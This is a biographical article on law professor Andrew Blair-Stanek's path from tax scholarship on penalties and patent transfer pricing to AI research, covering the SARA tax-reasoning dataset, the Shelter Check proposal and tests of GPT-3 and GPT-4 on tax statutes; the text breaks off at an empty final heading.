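# Andrew Blair-Stanek: from tax law professor to legal AI researcher

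## Programmer, tax lawyer and tax scholar, 2000 to 2019

Andrew Blair-Stanek is a professor of law at the University of Maryland who uses artificial intelligence to look for flaws in tax law. He wrote software at Microsoft, practised tax law in Washington and became a tenured tax scholar. He then earned a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University while still on the law faculty. Few tax professors can run their own experiments on AI systems, which makes his path unusual.

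Congress passes US tax statutes, the Treasury Department writes regulations under them, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, issues rulings. These texts, along with treaties and court decisions, are the tax-law authorities that determine what a company owes in US tax. Tax avoidance means openly arranging a transaction so that less tax is due under the authorities, and it is lawful. Tax evasion involves deceit, such as hiding income from the IRS, and is a crime. Much of tax lawyers' work for large clients is designing tax-minimization strategies, which are planned series of steps that use the wording of the authorities to lower tax. An abusive strategy, called a tax shelter, fits the words of the law but produces a saving that lawmakers never intended, and a court may disallow it.

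The AI systems in Blair-Stanek's later work are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer written requests called prompts. A prompt might contain a section of the tax code, a few facts about a married couple, and a question about how much tax they owe.

### From Microsoft to tax practice

Blair-Stanek earned his first degree at Princeton in 2000, in mathematics with a minor in computer science. According to his curriculum vitae on the University of Maryland Carey School of Law website, he worked at Microsoft from 2000 to 2005 as a software design engineer on Microsoft Project, a program for planning work, and its server version. He is the inventor on two US patents from his time as an engineer, both concerning hierarchical lists, in which items can contain other items, as folders contain subfolders. Patent 7,617,204 covers conditional navigation through such lists,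 and patent 7,580,951 covers lists that are "user-localizable". Localizing software means adapting it to a language or region.

He graduated from Yale Law School in 2008. As a student, he published a note that used insurance law to interpret the tax code's provisions on losses and medical expenses, and his later scholarship continued to apply ideas from one field of law to another. He clerked for a year for Judge Paul Niemeyer of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, then worked from 2009 to 2012 in the tax group of McDermott Will & Emery (now McDermott Will & Schulte) in Washington. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, his fields at the firm included bankruptcy taxation, intellectual property transactions and international tax planning. He wrote opinions on the tax treatment of international structures and assessed the risk of losing in litigation over them. He also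 drafted requests for private letter rulings, in which the IRS tells one taxpayer how it will treat a transaction.

In autumn 2011, while still an associate at the firm, he presented a paper at nine law schools, including Maryland. He became an assistant professor there in 2012, an associate professor in 2015 and a full professor with tenure in 2017.

### When a smaller penalty deters more

*Tax in the Cathedral* (Blair-Stanek, 2013), a paper about penalties, borrowed a distinction that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972. Suppose a factory's smoke harms the neighbours. Under a liability rule, the factory pays for the harm and may carry on, so it pollutes only when the gain exceeds the damage. Under a property rule, the sanction is so heavy that no rational owner would incur it. For example, a court might order the factory to stop or strip it of all its profits. Scholars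 had applied this distinction across the law, but they assumed that tax had only liability rules.

Blair-Stanek's counterexample is a university that holds the tax status of a public charity. If it runs a commercial parking lot, it breaches the requirement to operate exclusively for exempt purposes. The law applies a liability rule to this breach, so the university keeps its status and pays a special tax roughly equal to what an ordinary company would owe on the lot. If the university hands out leaflets urging voters to defeat a member of Congress, the law applies a property rule and takes away the status. The university then owes tax on all its income, and its donors lose their deductions.

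Blair-Stanek's model of the IRS's incentives suggested that in many cases a harsher property rule deters less than a liability rule. The agency prefers remedies in proportion to the offence and responds to political and media pressure, so it will often not want all the money that a property rule would bring in. A liability rule also spares taxpayers some of the cost of complying with ambiguous requirements. He still favoured keeping some property rules in the tax code, since they can be the better choice where, for instance, the harm is expensive to calculate.

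### Patents that move abroad

His next two major articles dealt with a problem close to his old practice. A company can move a patent to another country on paper, which it can't do with a factory. For example, a US company might own a patent worth $150 million, meaning that the profits it expects from the patent are worth that much today. It transfers the patent to its own subsidiary in Ireland for $50 million. At the 35 percent corporate rate of the time, it pays $17.5 million of US tax on that price. Tax on the full value would have been $52.5 million, so the low price saves $35 million. The Irish subsidiary receives the later profits and, with some further rerouting, pays almost no tax on them.

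The law requires an "arm's-length" price, the price that an unrelated buyer would pay. But companies rarely sell their most promising patents to strangers, so there is usually no such price to look up. In *Just Compensation as Transfer Prices* (2016), Blair-Stanek explained that the price instead comes from appraisers whom the company picks and pays, working under regulations that allow a wide range of answers. He insisted that this is not tax fraud, because the company documents its valuation and gives the papers to the IRS on request. His main example was Gilead Sciences, which told investors in 2013 that the patent on its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi was "domiciled in Ireland". The pills cost about $1 each to make and sold for $1,000. Nobody knows how much such transfers cost the Treasury, but estimates ran as high as $111 billion a year. *Tax Avoidance Networks and the Push for a "Historic"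 Global Tax Reform*, a study of patent applications and transactions worldwide, gives further evidence that multinationals favour tax havens, both for new applications and for patents that they buy.

Some structures involved more than a single transfer. Hwang (2018), in *Thinking Outside the (Patent) Box*, a policy brief for the Roosevelt Institute, describes the "Double Irish". A US parent licenses its intellectual property to an Irish company that it manages from Bermuda, which makes the company resident in Bermuda under Irish law. That company sublicenses the rights to a second Irish company, which sells to customers and pays nearly all its income to the first as royalties. A US rule against avoidance through payments between related companies would normally apply to those royalties. But another US rule, known as "check the box", lets the parent treat the two Irish companies as one, so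 US tax law ignores the royalties between them. The saving depends on how the Irish residence rule and the two US rules interact. Fortune (2020) reported that one of the Irish laws behind the scheme expired on January 1, 2020.

In the 2016 article, Blair-Stanek gave two reasons for not simply fixing the tax rules. First, thousands of treaties contain the arm's-length standard and the principle that a subsidiary is a separate taxpayer, so a country that abandoned them on its own would break its treaties. Second, a company will always know more about its patent than the IRS does. The IRS had lost both prominent court cases over intellectual property transfers in the preceding decade.

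### Using the company's own price against it

In *Intellectual Property Law Solutions to Tax Avoidance* (2015), Blair-Stanek proposed countering tax avoidance by changing patent law and leaving tax law alone. He had pitched the idea to practitioners in a 2014 Law360 article, *The Untapped Gold Mine Of Transfer-Price Evidence*. The proposal starts from the fact that a patent is worth little unless its owner can enforce it.

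Suppose the company with the $150 million patent sues a competitor for infringement. The competitor demands the transfer-pricing papers, which, as Hwang explains, are not privileged, and finds the figure of $50 million. It can then use that figure at almost every stage of the case:

1. Validity and scope. A broad monopoly is worth more than a narrow one, so the competitor argues that a company which set a low price conceded that its patent deserved little protection, or none.
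2. Damages. These usually follow lost profits or royalties. If the company claims $30 million on the footing that the patent is worth $150 million, the same share of $50 million is $10 million.
3. Injunction. A court that is asked to halt the competitor's sales wants proof of harm that money cannot repair, which is harder to show for an asset the owner valued cheaply.
4. Misuse. The competitor argues that courts should not enforce a patent whose owner has used it against public policy, here to avoid tax.

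In the example, lower damages alone would not deter the company. They would cost it $20 million, and only if it won a lawsuit, while the tax saving is $35 million. The risk of invalidity might deter it, because the company would lose the whole $150 million. A rise of about 23 percentage points in the chance of losing the patent would cancel the tax saving. Hwang adds that licence fees depend on what an owner could win in court, so a low transfer price would also cost companies that never sue. He backed the plan warmly, though he had received comments on his brief from Blair-Stanek. Much would depend on how much weight judges gave to a low price set for tax purposes, which is at best indirect evidence that an invention does not deserve a patent. Using that price to reduce damages seems easier. Wasserman and Blouin (2018), in *Tax Solutions to Patent Damages*, approached the subject from patent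 law, where courts struggle to set royalties because so few licences are public.

*Just Compensation as Transfer Prices* applied the same idea to the government's power to take property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the United States may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Blair-Stanek proposed that it take a random share of the patents that companies move to tax havens, pay each owner the transfer price the owner had chosen, and let anyone use the invention. For drugs, this would bring in cheap generic versions immediately. A Senate investigation had found that Gilead first planned to charge $60,000 for a course of Sovaldi but settled on $84,000. Gilead projected that the higher price would raise profits by about 25 percent and that about 10 percent of patients would lose access.

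The mathematics is short. Let *a* be the true value of the patent and *p* the declared price. Under the law of the time the company gained 0.35(*a* − *p*) by underpricing, less the expected cost of an IRS audit. If the government takes one patent in four, the company also loses *a* − *p* a quarter of the time, and its expected gain falls to

0.35(*a* − *p*) − 0.25(*a* − *p*) = 0.10(*a* − *p*),

again less the cost of an audit. Each dollar of underpricing now brings 10 cents instead of 35, so the risk of penalties outweighs it sooner and the company declares a higher price. Nor does it pay to declare too much in the hope of a windfall: an extra dollar brings 25 cents on average from the government and costs 35 cents in tax. This was the proportionate sanction of the 2013 article at work, and Blair-Stanek cited that article for the point.

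Drug companies would object that takings discourage research. He replied that the average company still does better than if it had never moved the patent. In the example, the average company comes out $10 million ahead before audit costs, but a company whose patent is taken ends up $65 million behind, a loss that a firm with one successful drug might not easily absorb.

He argued that "arm's-length" price and "fair market value", the constitutional measure of compensation, are almost the same standard. No reported case had used a transfer price in this way. The closest case he found was from Kansas, where an owner had valued land at $2.7 million for property tax, then asked for at least $30 million when the county took it and some adjoining land. The state's supreme court admitted the earlier figure as evidence but did not hold the owner to it.

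The plan also works only if the chance of a taking is below the tax rate, and in 2017 the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act lowered the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. At that rate, a 25 percent chance of a taking would reward companies for overpricing. Hwang thought the Act was unlikely to invalidate the proposals as a whole, and that seems right, but the chance of a taking would have to be set below 21 percent.

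These articles probably laid the groundwork for Blair-Stanek's work on AI. Georgetown Law describes his research interest as using AI to identify tax-minimization strategies before taxpayers use them. The Double Irish is such a strategy, relying on a gap that appears only when someone reads several rules together. His concern about the IRS's lack of information also seems to carry over, since in patent transfers, as with shelters, the taxpayer's advisers know the plan before the IRS does.

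### Crises and private tax contracts

*Tax in the Cathedral* had included a passage on rules that change from one kind to the other when a financial crisis strikes. Blair-Stanek (2017) devoted a whole article, *Crises and Tax*, to how law should respond to storms, epidemics and financial collapses. The *Duke Law Journal* published it in 2018. Its main case is the IRS's conduct in 2008 and 2009. He found that the agency's tax relief cost more than the bank bailouts that Congress passed, but that many of the measures covered too few taxpayers, resulting in layoffs and foreclosures that the IRS could have prevented.

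*Contractual Tax Reform* (2020), written with the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, is the last and most speculative of the five articles. Under the proposal, taxpayers could sign up with a private intermediary that offered its own tax rules, such as lower rates for people who give up deductions that encourage wasteful behaviour. The intermediary would collect their payments and owe the government at least what they would have paid otherwise. That sum would be estimated from the actual payments of applicants chosen at random to stay under the ordinary tax code. Blair-Stanek was presenting versions of the idea by 2014. In the published article, he and Abramowicz argued that advances in artificial intelligence had made it feasible. By then he had begun to work with computer scientists at Johns Hopkins.

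## Joining a Johns Hopkins computing lab and proposing Shelter Check, 2020 to early 2023

Blair-Stanek did his doctorate under Benjamin Van Durme, an associate professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins. Van Durme works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to UMBC's *Benjamin Van Durme*, he led text research at a Johns Hopkins center for language technology. Microsoft's *Ben Van Durme* also lists him as a principal researcher there.

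Nils Holzenberger, the third member of the team, joined the lab before Blair-Stanek. Télécom Paris, where he is now an associate professor, dates his doctorate under Van Durme from September 2017 to November 2022. Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* reports that the three began looking into AI and tax minimization in 2020. Blair-Stanek was listing Johns Hopkins as a second affiliation by then. In his seminar slides, *Statutory Reasoning*, Holzenberger (2021) showed Van Durme as adviser to them both. Blair-Stanek received his doctorate in 2026, according to the University of Maryland Carey School of Law.

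### A test of statutory reasoning

The team's first paper, *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020), dealt with statutory reasoning, which means applying written legal rules to the facts of a case to reach an answer. Language models learn mostly from words and facts that recur in many texts. A legal rule may appear only once and still hold because Congress enacted it, so a program has to read the rule and then apply it.

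To test whether programs could do this, the team built the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), a set of 376 short cases based on nine sections of the US tax code. The sections cover individual tax rates, marital status, dependents, exemptions and deductions, and the federal unemployment tax. The researchers cut narrow provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made the nine sections refer only to one another, so answers in SARA can differ from those under the real code. But the team kept much of what makes statutes hard to apply, including exceptions, cross-references, time limits and arithmetic.

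In 276 of the cases, the question is whether a provision applies to a person. The researchers wrote these in pairs, one case where the provision applies and one where it does not, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the other 100 cases, the question is how much tax someone owes, which can depend on any of the nine sections.

One yes-or-no case in Holzenberger's slides concerns a widow, Alice. She married Bob in 2008, and their son Charlie was born in 2004. Bob died in October 2016. In 2017 Alice had a gross income of $567,192, lived with Charlie in a house she maintained, and deducted $59,850 for a gift to charity. Charlie had no income. The question is whether section 2(a)(1), which defines a "surviving spouse", applies to Alice in 2017.

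Her spouse must have died in one of the two preceding years, and Bob died in 2016. She must maintain a household that is the main home of a dependent child. Her son Charlie lives with her, but section 152 determines whether he counts as a dependent. She must also be entitled to a deduction for him under section 151. The charity deduction is irrelevant, although a careless reader might match it to the word "deduction" in the statute. Finally, she must pay more than half the cost of the household, which the facts imply, so the answer is yes.

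The status affects the tax because section 1 gives surviving spouses the same rates as married couples who file together. Under SARA's version of the code, a surviving spouse with taxable income of $50,000 owes $5,535 plus 28 percent of the amount above $36,900, or $9,203. Someone filing as "head of household", another status open to some single parents, would owe $10,152.

The researchers also wrote a program that solves every case. They used Prolog, a language in which a programmer enters rules and facts and the computer works out what follows from them. They translated the nine sections into rules by hand, and each case into facts. For instance, a sentence saying that Alice and Bob married became four facts: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on a certain date. They designed the program to get a perfect score, which showed that the cases have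 definite answers that follow from the text and a little common sense. A researcher had already put part of Canada's Income Tax Act into Prolog by 1987. This approach requires experts to translate each law and each set of facts, and one small mistake can ruin the result.

The team then tried the machine-reading models of the day, which need no hand translation. The main one was Google's language model BERT. On the 100 yes-or-no cases held back for testing, all the models scored between 47 and 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. On the 20 held-back cases about tax owed, an answer counted as correct if it was off by less than $5,000 or 10 percent of the true tax, whichever was larger. Always answering $11,023 would get 4 of the 20 right, and the best model got 5.

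Taking the statutes away hardly changed the scores, so the models were evidently not using them. The method itself seems sound, because the same BERT setup scored 73.6 percent at judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another. Training BERT further on 900 million tokens (words and pieces of words) from court opinions did not help either, and the resulting model scored 48 or 49 percent on SARA. It was better than two lawyers at spotting terms that *Black's Law Dictionary* defines, but the lawyers saw only three passages each and, unlike the model, had not been trained on the dictionary's conventions.

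Holzenberger and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that simply applying a large language model would probably not help. In BigDATAwire's *AI Experts Aim to Combat Tax Loopholes Costing Billions* (2023), Blair-Stanek said the much larger GPT-3 scored about 70 percent on basic yes-or-no questions about the tax code, which he considered poor.

The SARA paper credits a law professor with checking that the cases were coherent and plausible, and according to Holzenberger's slides, a tax law professor also checked how the team had interpreted the statutes. This was presumably Blair-Stanek, the only law professor among the authors. Other details also suggest a tax lawyer's involvement. The $5,000 and 10 percent limits follow the code's penalty rule for a "substantial understatement" of tax, and the team picked tax cases out of 1.7 million federal decisions using clues such as whether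 the Commissioner of Internal Revenue was a party.

Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021) continued this work without Blair-Stanek in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*. They split the task into four parts: finding the terms in a statute that a case must fill in, such as "taxpayer" or "household"; recognizing when two terms mean the same person or thing; working out the statute's logical structure; and filling in the values from the case. Their baseline for the first two parts was fully correct on only about a fifth of subsections. SARA is still in use. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used it in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* to test a system that combines language models with a symbolic solver, which reasons by formal rules like the Prolog program.

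### Tax analogies and narrative chains

Blair-Stanek's next two papers with Van Durme relied on counting which words and events occur together. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2021) published *AI for Tax Analogies and Code Renumbering* in *Tax Notes Federal*, a journal for tax professionals, with some funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They used word2vec, a Google program that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, which can be added and subtracted. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the nearest vector to the result is the one for "queen".

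They ran the program on 188 million words of tax decisions and IRS private letter rulings, treating each citation as a single word. Section 351 of the tax code lets people form a corporation without immediate tax on the property they put in. When they subtracted the vector for "corporation" from the vector for section 351 and added the one for "partnership", the result was closest to section 721, which does the same for partnerships. They report several such successes but no overall success rate, and they warn that the free online tool will sometimes give nonsensical responses. The team had tried similar tax vectors on SARA the year before, and the results were no better than chance.

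The vectors also suggested how Congress might reorganize the code. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found 192 sections whose vectors were closer to another subchapter than to their own. The strongest example was section 1032, under which a corporation owes no tax when it receives property in exchange for its own stock. It is in a subchapter on gains and losses from property, near a section on theft and fire, but judges and the IRS use it together with the rules on corporations. Renumbering has a drawback they did not discuss, which is that decades of cases and rulings cite the old numbers.

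The following year they moved into general language research. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2022), in *Improved Induction of Narrative Chains via Cross-Document Relations*, studied narrative chains, which are sets of events that tend to involve the same person. In one of their examples, someone commits a crime, pleads, receives a sentence and serves it. The standard way to find such chains uses a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two events *a* and *b*,

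PMI = log [ P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ],

where P is the probability that an event appears among those involving a given person in a document. PMI is zero if the events are independent and rises as they occur together more often than chance would predict.

This measure treats every document separately. Court opinions, though, cite earlier opinions on similar matters, and the authors wanted to use that information. They collected 965,467 federal cases since 1970, with more than 10 million citations between them, and tried four new versions of PMI. The best one looks at pairs of cases in which one cites the other:

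log [ P(*a* and *b* in both cases) / (P(*a* in both) × P(*b* in both)) ].

Judges choose citations somewhat unpredictably. According to the paper, the result was good because every probability below the line already accounts for that choice.

For the test, they removed one event from each of 27,324 chains and had each measure rank the candidates to fill the gap. The right event was among the top 50 in 25.2 percent of chains with the new measure and 15.9 percent with standard PMI. Two of the other versions did much worse, at about 6 percent. The new measure clearly beat standard PMI, but the paper does not compare it with the neural networks that other researchers were already using for this task by 2022.

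### The Shelter Check project

In August 2022, Van Durme began a three-year grant of $597,369 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. The award record, *Computational Statutory Reasoning*, lists three problems: deciding which statutes apply to a case, predicting how a new statute would affect cases already decided, and recognizing when one case is a precedent for another. It also lists a practical goal, finding tax-avoidance strategies that arise when sensible rules interact in ways their drafters did not foresee.

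That December, *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed software for the purpose. The paper began with *Peracchi v. Commissioner*, a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court ruled for a taxpayer and then considered whether its ruling would permit some exotic tax shelter. The judges lacked the tax expertise and resources to answer properly, and they covered the question in two paragraphs. With Shelter Check, a law clerk would upload the draft opinion, and the software would look for ways to combine it with existing law to lower someone's tax. The judges could then narrow the ruling. Congressional staff could check bills the same way, and the IRS could check regulations and rulings.

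The IRS and most researchers were taking an approach that Blair-Stanek and his coauthors called "bottom-up". They fed tax returns and other records into machine-learning models to find patterns that auditors would miss. Shelter Check would work "top-down", from the text of the tax-law authorities. Its great advantage is that it could find a strategy before taxpayers used it. A strategy shows up in tax returns only after enough taxpayers have used it, perhaps years later. Outside researchers could also take part, because the legal texts, unlike tax returns, are public. And nobody would have to code the law by hand, as the team had done for SARA's nine sections. Doing that for all of tax law would be prohibitively expensive, with 1.7 million words in the tax code, 11.4 million in the regulations and 51,230 federal court decisions.

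The bottom-up approach has more data on taxpayers. The IRS receives 261 million returns a year and 4.6 billion information returns, the forms on which employers, banks and others report payments. Van Durme and colleagues accepted that combining the approaches might work best. For example, strategies the software found in the law could guide a search through tax returns.

Their leading example is a strategy that the accounting firm PwC sold to US companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a subsidiary holds $100 million. If it paid the money to its US parent as a dividend, the parent would owe tax under the law at the time. The parent would also owe tax, under section 956 of the code, if the subsidiary instead bought US property such as the parent's own stock. But section 956 measured the taxable amount by the property's "basis", which is roughly what tax law treats as the owner's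 cost. The IRS had ruled in 1974, for a different kind of transaction, that a corporation that swaps its own stock for another company's stock has a basis of zero in the stock it receives.

PwC combined the two. The US parent set up a new US subsidiary, and the foreign subsidiary gave this company its cash and some of its own stock in exchange for the new company's stock. On PwC's reading of the ruling, the basis of that stock was zero, so the taxable amount under section 956 was also zero, and $100 million had come to the United States untaxed. The 1974 ruling had looked unfavourable to taxpayers, since a low basis normally means more tax on a later sale, so the authors wanted to check every new authority, including those that seem to favour the government. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. According to a footnote, one of the authors had briefly done legal research for a taxpayer in a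 court case over the strategy. This was very likely Blair-Stanek, the only one of the three who had practised law.

Despite its name, Shelter Check would look for every kind of tax-minimization strategy, including lawful ones. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), business owners combined two tax breaks. One exempted certain export companies from tax on their commissions, and the other let Roth IRAs, a type of retirement account, grow tax-free. The owners put the export companies under the ownership of their retirement accounts. The IRS objected, but an appeals court upheld the arrangement because Congress had enacted both breaks. Shelter Check was meant to catch such cases too, since the Treasury loses money either way and the IRS cannot stop a lawful strategy in court. The software would only flag these strategies, and whether to close each one would be a political question for lawmakers.

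The size of the search depends on what the software checks. If there are 100,000 authorities and each strategy combines two of them, checking one new ruling against the rest takes 100,000 comparisons, while searching all existing law takes 4,999,950,000. Many strategies need more than two rules, and the Double Irish needed three. A full search for three-authority strategies would cover about 167 trillion combinations, so the software would need good shortcuts.

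Van Durme and colleagues acknowledged that the necessary AI did not exist yet, unless some firm was keeping it secret. They divided the work into two parts, semantic parsing and strategy modelling. Semantic parsing would turn each text into a structured record of the parties, their transactions and the legal result. SARA was preparation for parsing statutes, and the narrative chains paper was preparation for parsing court decisions. Strategy modelling would then combine the records into a plan, which takes some invention. In the PwC case, someone had to think of creating the new US subsidiary. They suggested three approaches to strategy modelling. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to reach a goal. In this case, simulated taxpayers would try to maximize their wealth. Another was to have a language model write many possible strategies and check each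 against the parsed law. A third was to predict links between distant areas of tax law, using an approach other researchers had used to generate scientific hypotheses.

Human tax lawyers would review whatever the software found. Blair-Stanek and his coauthors therefore preferred too many suggestions to too few, because lawyers are good at rejecting implausible strategies but bad at foreseeing new ones. Review would also let the software skip some hard legal concepts. Suppose a foreigner who owes no US tax paid $10 million for an asset now worth $1 million. A US taxpayer pays $1 million to become the beneficiary of a trust that holds the asset. A second trust then takes the asset and sells it for $1 million, and under the trust rules the US taxpayer can claim the foreigner's $9 million loss without having lost any money. The plan works only if the taxpayer has a particular legal power over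 the second trust. The software could assume that this power is possible and let a lawyer confirm it.

### Accounting firms and the race for the technology

Advisers could use the same technology to find shelters for their clients. Van Durme and colleagues borrowed terms from computer security, where "white-hat" hackers look for flaws to get them fixed and "black-hat" hackers exploit them. The researchers worried that tax advisers could more easily afford the computing power for a full search than academics or the IRS could.

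They therefore asked the IRS or Congress to make AI-found strategies "reportable transactions", which taxpayers must disclose to the IRS. Some existing categories already depend on how a deal came about, such as when an adviser demands confidentiality or promises to refund fees if the IRS wins. The new category would cover only strategies found with AI tools that are not available to the public, so that ordinary legal research software and Excel would not trigger it. That exemption now looks very wide, because Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, reported success with a chatbot that anyone can use. The rule as they first drafted it would apparently not cover a strategy found that way.

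Blair-Stanek repeated the warning to journalists in the spring of 2023. In Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*, he said that big law firms, and especially the big four accounting firms, might already be working on such a tool, "and we have no idea about it". One sign might be falling tax receipts from corporations and very wealthy people. He offered no evidence that any firm had such a tool, but the concern was reasonable, since a firm that had found a profitable strategy would have good reason to keep it secret. Van Durme similarly said that a better-funded corporate effort could be making faster progress than his team.

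Press coverage of the project often gave a figure for the money at stake, usually the wrong one. BigDATAwire put the annual tax gap at around $500 billion and attributed it to the manipulation of tax laws. The team's own later paper, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), cites the IRS for a cost of more than $600 billion a year. The official tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, as Route Fifty correctly explained. It includes all unpaid tax, even on unreported cash jobs, so it is far too broad a measure of the cost of shelters. It also leaves out strategies that succeed. The owners in *Summa Holdings* owed no tax on the savings that the court allowed, so those savings are not part of the gap. The NSF award record has a more careful estimate, that tax-avoidance strategies cost the government "billions of dollars".

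GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, encouraged Blair-Stanek. He told Route Fifty that it was much better than GPT-3 at reasoning with statutes, and that tax suits computers because each question ultimately has a single number as its answer. The team still had no easy way to match the judgment of a human tax professional. BigDATAwire quoted him as saying of Shelter Check, "I'm planning to spend the rest of my career trying to make it work."

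## Measuring how language models fail at legal text, 2023 to 2025

Shelter Check would need a language model that can read a statute and apply it correctly. Between 2023 and 2025, Blair-Stanek and his coauthors published four studies of how well language models handled statutes and other legal text. Newer models have since scored much higher on SARA.

### GPT-3 and the invented statutes

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave the most capable GPT-3 model SARA's 100 held-back yes-or-no cases. They left out the cases about tax owed because GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic with large numbers. They tried ten versions of the prompt. Some included the statute, some began with solved cases, and some ended with "Let's think step by step", which other researchers had found improved answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

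| Solved cases in the prompt | Statute, "step by step" | Statute | No statute, "step by step" | No statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 71 | 49 | 38 |
| Four similar cases | 60 | 48 | 48 | 53 |
| Ten cases with reasoning | not tried | 57 | not tried | 57 |

Always giving the same answer scores 50 percent, and the best earlier system, built on BERT, had scored 59 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Only the 71 percent result was significantly better than the earlier system, and it may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the best of ten prompts on the same 100 cases.

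GPT-3 had evidently been trained on the tax code, since it could identify eight of SARA's nine sections from their text without the section numbers. But its recall was unreliable. In one case where the prompt left out the statute, GPT-3 misquoted a rule about brothers and sisters and cited it to section 152(d)(2)(A) instead of 152(d)(2)(B). The SARA scores were therefore hard to interpret, because a wrong answer could come from bad reasoning or faulty recall, and a right answer might not require reasoning.

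The team therefore wrote a program that generates statutes about things that do not exist. One of them, slightly condensed, has three subsections:

- 1001(a): a "rolang" is any soultratessly or parkinse.
- 1001(b): a "soultratessly" is any oxideney or chastiles.
- 1001(c): a "parkinse" is any portle or frestes.

The prompt adds that Alexis is a portle and asks whether section 1001(b) applies to her. It does not apply, because a portle is a parkinse under (c) and a parkinse is a rolang under (a). GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly and then answered that (b) applied. The prompt contained everything GPT-3 needed, and because the program had made up the terms, GPT-3 could not have memorized the law or confused it with an older version.

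This statute is "two wide" because each term covers two things, and "two deep" because it has two levels of definitions. GPT-3 correctly answered 78 percent of questions about statutes of this size. The score fell to 70 percent when each term covered three things and 69 percent when it covered four. Adding a third level of definitions had a less consistent effect.

Of 2,272 errors, 2,204 were false positives, in which GPT-3 concluded that a provision applied when it did not. The right answer was no for half the questions, so GPT-3 probably got about four in ten of those wrong even on the simplest statutes. The team later asked models to judge tax strategies and found a similar agreement bias, a tendency to approve what the prompt presents.

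Blair-Stanek and colleagues concluded that the results raised doubts about using GPT-3 for basic legal work. That was fair for a lawyer who pastes in an unfamiliar statute and asks a single question, but it is less clear that GPT-3 couldn't follow the logic. Phrasing mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked instead whether Alexis was a rolang "as per" section 1001(b), accuracy was only 52 percent. Two solved examples in the prompt raised the score on the simplest statutes from 78 to 100 percent. Part of the difficulty may have been working out what it means for a definition to "apply" to someone. Still, even with examples, GPT-3 reached only 81 percent on statutes three wide and three deep, and many real statutes are far more complex.

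In April 2023, BigDATAwire quoted Blair-Stanek as calling GPT-3 "completely baffled by the tax code". That description fits the five prompts that scored between 38 and 53 percent, but it is too harsh for the best-scoring prompt. In a May interview with Route Fifty, he called GPT-4, the next model, "just a very fantastic technology". OpenAI had already used a tax problem to demonstrate GPT-4's abilities by then.

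### The tax problem in OpenAI's demonstration

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in a livestream on March 14, 2023. Its co-founder Greg Brockman pasted in what he called about 16 pages of tax code, along with some facts about a married couple named Alice and Bob, and asked for their 2018 tax. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) showed that the facts came word for word from SARA, including the opening percent sign, which marks a comment in Prolog. The "tax code" was SARA's shortened version, with gaps in the numbering where the team had cut paragraphs.

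GPT-4 answered $10,597.68, and the presenter treated this as correct. It matches the answer in SARA's file, $10,598, but not the real law. The couple earned $78,981 and took a standard deduction of $24,000, which left $54,981 of taxable income. SARA's rates date from the 1990s, and they give

$5,535 + 0.28 × ($54,981 − $36,900) = $10,597.68.

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act had lowered the rates for 2018 to 10 percent on the couple's first $19,050 and 12 percent on the rest, so they actually owed

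$1,905 + 0.12 × ($54,981 − $19,050) = $6,216.72.

The team had cut the subsection with the new rates when it simplified the code. After the team restored it, GPT-4 gave the right figure of $6,216.72. In the livestream, GPT-4 had correctly applied a version of the code that differed from the actual law. A tax preparer who pastes in an outdated or abridged statute could get a similarly convincing wrong answer.

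The researchers then ran GPT-4 on all of SARA. It answered 186 of the 276 yes-or-no cases correctly, or 67 percent. That is no better than GPT-3's best result, but the test was harder. GPT-4 had to find the relevant rule among all nine sections, while GPT-3's best prompt contained only the most relevant section. In one case, GPT-4 answered that Alice could take an exemption for Bob, which the statute doesn't allow for couples who file jointly, as they did.

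On the 100 cases about tax owed, GPT-4 came within $1 of the right answer in 31, within 1 percent in 46 and within 10 percent in 76. It declined to answer two. Blair-Stanek and colleagues reviewed its reasoning in the 22 cases where it was off by at least 10 percent and found that every error was a misreading of the statute, with no arithmetic mistakes. The most common error, in ten cases, was to deny taxpayers a personal exemption for years between 2010 and 2017, although the statute removed it only for 2018 to 2025. In two cases, GPT-4 left out the federal unemployment tax on wages the taxpayer had paid.

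The livestream example was unrepresentative, since GPT-4 got fewer than a third of such cases exactly right. The article is a weaker guide to how GPT-4 would do on actual tax returns. The statutes in SARA are shorter and clearer than the real tax code, which makes the test easier, but GPT-4 did not have the software and official forms that a preparer would use.

### Looking up a line or a clause

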